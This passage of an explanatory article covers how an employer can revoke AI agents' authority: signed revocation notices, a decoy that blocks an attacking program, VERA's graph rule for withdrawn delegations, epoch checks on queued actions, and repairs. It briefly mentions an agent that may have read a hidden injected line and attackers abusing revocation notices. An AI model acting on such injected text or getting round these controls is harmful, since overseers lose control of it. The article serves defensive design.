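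The OpenID Shared Signals Framework is a standard way to send such notices. One system transmits signed events, and others subscribe to them. Kasselman and colleagues recommend it with either of two sets of event types. One, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, covers changes to sessions and access. The other, Risk Incident Sharing and Coordination, mainly covers the security of accounts. In simplified form, the notice to the email service might be:

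```
{
  "iss": "https://auth.shop.example",
  "aud": "https://email.shop.example",
  "iat": 1791194540,
  "jti": "signal-31",
  "sub_id": { "format": "opaque", "id": "session-7f3a" },
  "events": { "session-revoked": { "event_timestamp": 1791194540 } }
}
```

The `sub_id` field identifies what the notice is about. If it named Maria instead of the session, the email service might log her out of her own work. The service also has to find which of its tokens belong to `session-7f3a`, which is another reason to put the session identifier in every token.

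The draft by Kasselman and colleagues requires a service notified of a change to stop using cached decisions and tokens that are no longer valid, and to enforce the change "without undue delay". The service might end the session, reduce its privileges or check the policy again. The draft doesn't specify a time limit in seconds, and services that haven't subscribed receive no notifications.

Ghifiardi measured how quickly a similar arrangement could block an attacker. An attacking program with a valid token logged in to a decoy server. The decoy raised an alert, and the service refused the attacker's next export at most 303 milliseconds after the login began. All 100 requests that a legitimate program made after the block succeeded. An earlier version took at most 266 milliseconds. Each figure comes from a single run on one machine.

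An attacker could misuse this mechanism to shut down other people's agents. Ghifiardi's system therefore accepted alerts only from the decoy server's verified address, required a signature on each notice, and rejected notices that were repeated or more than 30 seconds old.

### Withdrawing one delegation among several

Zhou and Zhang note that a sub-agent can continue after the agent that started it has changed its plan. Ending the right sub-agents is harder when several employees' agents share them, because ending every sub-agent could interrupt someone else's task.

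Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a rule for such cases. They treat delegations as a graph, in which each arrow means that one party has passed authority to another. Suppose Maria's refund agent and Tom's delivery agent both use the same email agent:

```
Maria → refund agent → payment agent → payment company's agent
        refund agent → email agent
Tom   → delivery agent → email agent
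```

The employer withdraws Maria's delegation to the refund agent, which is the first arrow. VERA removes the parties that have lost every route back to a person:

```
T = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})
```

`G` is the graph and `e` is the withdrawn arrow. `reach(G)` is the set of parties that a person's authority reaches, and the backslash means "except those in". Here `T` contains the refund agent, the payment agent and the payment company's agent. The email agent keeps its authority because Tom's delegation still reaches it.

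Simpler methods revoke too many agents or too few. Revoking everything below the refund agent would also stop the email agent, which Tom still needs. Revoking only agents inside the shop would miss the payment company's agent, which would keep acting after its authority had ended.

When an employer withdraws several delegations at once, the system must calculate their combined effect in one step. If the employer withdraws both delegations to the email agent and the system checks them separately, each check treats the other delegation as still valid, so the agent keeps its access. In simulations, Liu and colleagues found that separate checks missed at least one agent that should have lost access in about 21% of such cases.

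The researchers also replayed 1,960 withdrawals on workflows they had designed themselves in LangGraph, a common framework for agents. Revoking everything below the withdrawn arrow gave the same answer as VERA in 35.7% of cases, and staying within one organisation did so in 49.0%. These figures measure how often the simpler methods depart from VERA's rule, but not how much harm that causes. With 2,000 agents, VERA's calculation took about two milliseconds, and checking the signed evidence took just under half a second.

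VERA's rule works better for a withdrawn delegation than for a suspected attack. If the email agent has read the hidden line, Tom's delegation doesn't make the agent safe, so the employer should stop that delegation too. Even a safe agent should not finish Maria's email under Tom's authority, and giving it a separate session for each task avoids that confusion. VERA also assumes that notices arrive and that every organisation signs truthful records, and it doesn't suit tasks that need approval from two people at once.

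### Requests already on their way

Some of the agent's actions may still be in a queue when the session ends. The program that sends queued emails may still send them because they were approved when they entered the queue. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, suggests giving each state of an agent's authority a number, called an epoch. If Maria's email enters the queue under epoch 41 and the employer then stops the session, the epoch becomes 42. The email program compares the two numbers just before sending and refuses to send the email because they differ. This works only if the component that carries out the action makes the comparison, and Shajari tested the idea only with simulated financial trades.

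A refund is harder to handle if the shop has sent the request but received no reply. The agent can't check on it because its credentials no longer work, and it shouldn't get them back for this purpose. A separate recovery program, with permission to read payments but not make them, could look up the refund by its identifier while the money stays reserved in the shared budget.

What the employer can undo depends on the action:

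| Action | Possible repair | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Refund to the wrong customer | Cancel it before it settles, or ask for the money back | The customer may have spent it |
| Deleted data | Restore it from a separate backup, or within a grace period such as Railway's 48 hours | Changes made since the last backup |
| Exposed credential | Replace it, and search for uses of the old one | Anything a thief has already copied |
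| Email with another customer's address | Tell both customers and ask the recipient to delete it | The recipient has read it |

Repairs need separate authorization. Taking back €400 may involve charging a customer, which Maria's agent, and perhaps Maria herself, isn't allowed to do. Letting an agent make such repairs automatically gives it another powerful tool, and a false alarm could cause an unwanted charge. It would be safer for the recovery program to prepare the repair and for someone in accounts to approve it.
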